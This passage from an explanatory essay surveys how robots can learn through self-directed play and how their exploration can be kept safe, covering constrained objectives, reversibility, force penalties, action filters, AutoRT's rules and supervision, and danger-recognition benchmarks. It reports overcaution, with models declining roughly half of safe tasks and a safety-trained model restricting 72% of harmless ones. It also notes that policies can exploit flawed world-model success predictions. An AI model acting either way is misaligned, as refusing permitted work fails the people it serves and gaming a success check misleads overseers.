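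Robots also don't have to learn everything from their own data. V-JEPA 2-AC needed only 62 hours of robot recordings after its training on video, and the Princeton team improved a pretrained world model with 30 hours of play. *Teleoperation Data Is The Wrong Unit Of Scale for Physical AI*, a personal essay, describes policies that learned folding and packing from wearable recordings of people, with about an hour of data per task. These examples show that robots can get useful results without matching text hour for hour, but they cover a limited range of tasks and don't show how much data a general-purpose robot would need.

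The stronger objection to play is that it produces repetitive data. Goldberg notes that factories already have thousands of robots running around the clock, but that a robot making the same weld all day produces little useful training data. Mirchandani and colleagues found that they could discard much of their robots' practice data without hurting performance.

Goldberg's solution is to put robots to work on more varied jobs and save the recordings. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, collected 22 years of robot data in four years while its machines sorted over 100 million packages. He has a commercial interest in this approach, but it does have an economic advantage over play because customers pay for the robots' time. But there is little reason for a working robot to try an unusual grip on a customer's package, and its owner has good reason to prevent it.

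Adding variety may be the part of play that takes the most human work. Tether's arm could run for hours with hardly any help because it had two familiar objects and six chores that fit together. To add variety, people have to provide new objects, as the Princeton team did. Each new set may also need new chores, new resets and a new check that the VLM can recognise success. Once people have done that work, another hour of play takes little effort from them, but it also teaches the robot less than the hour before.

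## Whether exploration can be made safe

New objects and untried actions make an hour of play more informative, but they also make it more likely that something breaks. The safety objection to robot play is that a learner must try actions whose results it can't predict, some of which can't be undone, and that a reward for uncertainty encourages it to try them. If a robot has never pushed a glass off a table, its predictive models may disagree about that push more than about any other action within reach, so a reward for disagreement will send the arm towards the glass.

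Exploration can damage the robot, damage property or injure people. Worn-out grippers and broken cups cost the owner money, and an owner can reasonably decide that the data is worth a few of each, but nobody can reasonably decide that it is worth injuring a visitor. A laboratory can mostly avoid harming people by keeping them out of the arm's reach, but a household robot has to share a kitchen with them.

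### Why a limit on average cost is not enough

Researchers often define safe exploration as maximising reward while keeping the expected cost under a limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward (possibly intrinsic) at time $t$, $c_t$ measures any damage, and $d$ is the limit. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of self-improving robots, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that such a limit can still permit individual violations.

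Suppose the limit is $1 of expected damage per robot each night. One robot scratches a table every night, which costs $1. Another usually does no damage but has a 1 in 10,000 chance each night of starting a fire that costs $10,000. Both meet the limit. If a hundred robots of the second kind play every night for a year, the chance of at least one fire is about 97%.

Engineers can limit the probability of a fire instead of the average cost, but the risk still adds up. If $V_k$ is a violation in round $k$ and its probability is at most $\delta_k$, then

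$$\Pr(V_1 \text{ or } V_2 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } V_K) \le \sum_{k=1}^{K} \delta_k$$

To keep the hundred robots' combined yearly fire risk below 1% by this rule, each robot's nightly risk must be below about 1 in 3.65 million. Testing alone would take about 11 million robot-nights without a fire to show this with 95% confidence, or about 300 years with the same hundred robots.

Learning makes this harder still. According to the survey, each $\delta_k$ must remain valid as the robot changes, and a new policy may visit situations that the old tests did not cover. Risk also builds up during resets and during trials of policies that engineers later reject.

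### Being able to get back

Many exploration methods assume that a learner can eventually get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, reject this assumption because most physical systems would break before they had explored much. They call a policy safe at level $\delta$ if, when someone stops it at a time $T$, a return policy can bring the system back to its starting state $s_0$ with at least that probability:

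$$\Pr(\text{return from } s_T \text{ to } s_0) \ge \delta$$

A list of safe states and actions can't make exploration safe, because safety also depends on how often the robot does something. If a robot has a 1% chance of dropping a glass each time it carries one across a room, a single trip is fairly safe, but the chance of at least one drop over 100 trips is 63%. The robot also has to know the way back. If one door leads home and the other leads to a staircase it can't climb, it has to know which door leads home.

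Checking this condition exactly can take an impractical amount of computation, so Moldovan and Abbeel enforce a stricter condition that is easier to calculate. They tested it in a simulation of a rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars, using real height measurements. The rover could drive down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones, so a crater could trap it. The table shows how much each version reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps:

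| Required chance of getting back | Information gained |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A safety requirement can therefore improve exploration. But a strict requirement also limits how much a rover learns, since lowering it from 98% to 70% yielded nearly five times as much information. These results all come from the same stretch of terrain.

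Reversibility covers only what the state description includes. If an arm knocks a cup to the floor and then returns to its starting pose, it counts as having returned to its starting state unless the description also includes the cup. Leave no Trace's predictions about resets have the same limit.

### Limits on movement and penalties for force

The simplest safeguards don't require any predictions. The Princeton arm had limits on each joint and on its workspace, which held however bad its policy was. But these limits only restrict where the arm can move, so within them it can still crush a paper cup or tip water over a phone.

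Lowering the motors' maximum force would help only partly. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that hammering a nail or turning a lever takes a lot of force for a moment. The limit has to allow that, and the robot can then use the same force the rest of the time. They penalise sudden increases in force instead. If a fingertip senses force $f_t$ at time $t$, the impact is

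$$m_t = \max(0,\; f_{t+1} - f_t)$$

and the penalty for that fingertip is

$$r_t^{\text{f}} = -\big(1 - a(m_t)\big)\,m_t, \qquad a(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{2(m-2)}}$$

where $a(m)$ is how acceptable an impact is, from 0 to 1. An impact of 1 newton, about the weight of a small apple, costs 0.12. An impact of 5 newtons costs almost 5, about 40 times as much.

In simulation, a robot hand with this penalty and a reward for pressing a block learned to touch nothing, because it incurred the penalty before it ever earned the reward. Adding ordinary curiosity made the hand try unusual poses, but it still touched little. Curiosity about the penalty worked better: the agent predicted how large the penalty would be and got a reward when it was wrong, mainly for gentle contacts. Without a task, this hand touched objects with impacts of at most about 5 newtons per run, compared with 5 to 15 for ordinary curiosity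 without a penalty.

Huang and colleagues also trained a real five-fingered hand to press a foam block with more than 5 newtons of force. In a harder version, any impact above 3 newtons counted as breaking the block. The hand trained with curiosity about the penalty learned this version most consistently.

A penalty for hard impacts depends on what the fingertips can feel. A robot hand can gently nudge a vase off a shelf, and its sensors won't detect the vase hitting the floor. The penalty also can't prevent all hard impacts, because the hand has to experience some before it learns to avoid them.

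### Filters that check each action

A filter can block a dangerous action before it happens. One common kind, the *control barrier function*, assigns each state $x$ a safety margin $h(x)$ and limits how fast the margin can shrink. In a simple version, the filter allows an action only if

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Say the margin is the gripper's distance from the edge of the table and $\gamma$ is 0.2. A gripper 10 cm from the edge can move to 8 cm, then to 6.4 cm, and so on, but it never reaches the edge.

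The filter has to predict $x_{t+1}$, and exploration takes the robot where the filter's predictions are worst. If the arm is holding a carton heavier than the filter assumes, it may overshoot. Zhou and colleagues' survey lists a valid model and a feasible safe action among the assumptions behind barrier functions. Researchers have tried a more cautious approach on quadrotor drones, estimating the uncertainty and running only trials that the model predicts will meet a safety threshold. If no trial qualifies, exploration has to pause.

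Some systems switch to a backup controller when danger approaches, but this works only if the situation is still recoverable. Engineers can restore an earlier policy, but doing so won't repair physical damage such as a cracked gear.

Filters also affect the data. If the log contains only the actions the policy *proposed*, a world model may learn that a command to move past the edge leaves the gripper safely at 8 cm. The survey recommends recording both the proposed and the executed actions, partly because frequent corrections can hide an unsafe policy until someone removes the filter.

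### Practising where nothing can break

Practicing in a simulator or a learned world model best protects the people and objects around a robot, which can drop a thousand glasses there without hurting anyone. But this doesn't show that the policy it learns will be safe on a real robot. The simulator may have the wrong friction, and a policy can exploit cases where a learned model wrongly predicts success, as Yin and colleagues found.

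A robot that uses a learned world model to play safely needs to know how objects slip and fall before it starts, but it is supposed to learn this through play. Early play therefore has to rely on safeguards that don't need an accurate world model, such as workspace limits, soft objects and human supervision.

### Written rules and human supervision

The largest test of rules and supervision for robots that choose their own tasks took place at Google DeepMind. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) used 53 real robots, each with one arm and a wheeled base, in four office buildings where people were moving around. The robots collected 77,000 episodes over seven months, with more than 20 robots running at once at the peak. In about 95% of the episodes, a simple hand-written program for picking things up controlled the robot.

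A vision-language model described what each robot saw, and a language model proposed tasks. Its prompt included a "constitution" of rules, beginning with a version of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The researchers removed the duty to prevent harm through inaction, because the robots could do so little. They also ranked self-protection above obedience, since people might ask for tasks that would damage the robot. Other rules excluded tasks involving people or animals, sharp or electrical objects, anything heavier than a book, and anything that took two arms. The language model then rejected any of its own proposals that broke the rules.

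In a sample of 259 proposed tasks, the model doing this check rejected only 17 of the 31 that people judged unsuitable. It also rejected 28 of the 228 acceptable tasks. The 14 unsuitable tasks it missed were all meant for human operators, who refused to do them.

The rules made a large difference in five scenes that the researchers filled with hazards such as sharp items and lifelike toy animals. When both the proposing and the checking prompts included the rules, 83% of the remaining tasks were safe and feasible, compared with 15% when neither prompt did.

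Ahn and colleagues used other safeguards alongside the rules. They removed dangerous objects in advance, and every robot stopped if the force on its joints got too high. Unless barriers surrounded the robots, at least one person had to keep all of them in sight, with a physical stop button available. One person supervised three to five mobile robots, or up to eight that stayed in one place.

Supervision on this scale makes play more expensive. At three to five robots per person, eight hours of play by one robot takes 1.6 to 2.7 hours of a supervisor's time. Human reaction time also limits what supervision can prevent. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 25 cm in the half second it might take someone to react. Having the robot ask for help when it is uncertain doesn't solve this, because help may still arrive too late.

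### How well current models recognise danger

If a model could recognise danger as well as a careful person, robots would need less supervision. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) reports some progress on rules for robots. Constitutions that a program generated from data scored higher than human-written ones on the ASIMOV benchmark, reaching 84.3% alignment.

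AI models find it harder to recognise danger in a scene than in a description. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) used hospital injury reports to write scenarios and generate videos. The three best models at the time identified the likely injury from text in 92.3% of cases on average, but two of them did much worse with video. Models also struggled to apply a robot's physical limits to a picture, for example when asked to point only at objects that a particular gripper could hold. Even the best model broke the stated limits 38.6% of the time.

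Timing was another weakness. When asked to identify the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury, Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of people's answers in 56% of the videos.

Newer models make fewer dangerous mistakes but are often too cautious. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,632 tasks, using generated images rather than real robots. A model had to choose the right kind of response, such as going ahead, adding precautions or calling a person. It also had to identify any danger and propose a workable next step. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got all three right for 56.1% of single images and 61.5% of image sequences. It wrongly went ahead in fewer than 5% of the cases that called for precautions, a question, a refusal or human help. But it did not go ahead with 49% of the safe tasks shown in single images and 42% of those shown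 in sequences.

Safety training can make a model too cautious. Cui and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 40,000 examples. On image sequences, it no longer went ahead when it shouldn't have, but it also restricted 72% of harmless tasks. It handed 56% of recoverable failures to a person, up from 7%. A robot using this model during play would rarely do anything reckless, but it would skip many useful experiments and need someone nearby to fix problems it could have fixed itself.

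The model that chooses tasks may choose well, but the policy that carries them out can still move dangerously. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a benchmark for such policies, found that even the strongest often completed tasks unsafely. *HazardArena* (2026) pairs safe and unsafe scenes that require the same movement, to test whether a policy avoids an action because it is dangerous or because it can't perform it. For example, a robot that doesn't put a fork in a toaster may lack the skill to do so.

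### Rules for robots that learn among people

Industrial robots already have safety standards. Jindal and colleagues cite ISO 10218-1, which covers physical hazards, and ISO/TS 15066, which gives guidance on limiting the power and force of robots that work beside people. Both were written for traditional automation, but a robot that learns can behave differently a month after an inspector approves it.

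The European Union's new Machinery Regulation addresses part of this problem by requiring outside assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, and of some machines with such systems built in, according to a summary from the European Parliament. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation* from BAuA, Germany's occupational safety institute. In July 2026 the EU amended it together with the AI Act. The same law postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

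The category in the Parliament's summary covers learned systems that *ensure safety*, so a robot that learned to fold towels while a fixed, conventional system limited its force might fall outside it. That would give manufacturers a regulatory reason, as well as an engineering one, to keep the safety system separate from what the robot learns through play.

Zhou and colleagues found little evidence about whether a robot stays safe when its learning procedure keeps changing. Most of the studies they reviewed tested individual parts, such as a filter or a failure detector. They cite simulated experiments in which helping a robot remember its old tasks did not reliably keep it safe. After updating a policy, an engineer therefore has to recheck that the filter, the detector and the backup controller still work with it.

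### What the safeguards remove from the data

A safeguard that prevents accidents also keeps them out of the robot's training data. Suppose an arm makes 600 attempts in a night and would tip over a bowl in 5% of them. The log would contain 30 tips without a safeguard, but only three if a filter prevented nine out of ten. A world model trained on the filtered log may therefore predict that a careless reach will leave the bowl upright. If engineers then use that model to decide which actions are safe, the next filter will be worse because the first one prevented most of the accidents the model needed to learn from.

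The other safeguards prevent or reduce different events. Workspace limits prevent falls from the table, and impact penalties make hard collisions rare. AutoRT's rules exclude scissors and laptops. Supervisors prevent some events by stepping in.

Engineers can avoid some of this loss by making the surroundings safer instead of making the robot more cautious. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice model helicopter pilot who at first flies low enough to switch off the engine safely, and so can make mistakes and learn from them. A robot arm can also make mistakes safely if it practices with objects like a plush bear or a plastic cup. It can drop the cup a hundred times, and engineers can use the log to see exactly how its grip failed.

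A robot that practices with plastic cups won't learn what happens when glass hits a tiled floor, but internet video has plenty of examples. Combining practice with video could teach the robot how it loses its grip and why that matters, while breaking few glasses. For rare events that neither source covers, engineers can damage a few objects in planned trials behind a barrier. They can't injure people to teach a robot, so its safeguards against injuring people can't depend on it having learned from an injury.
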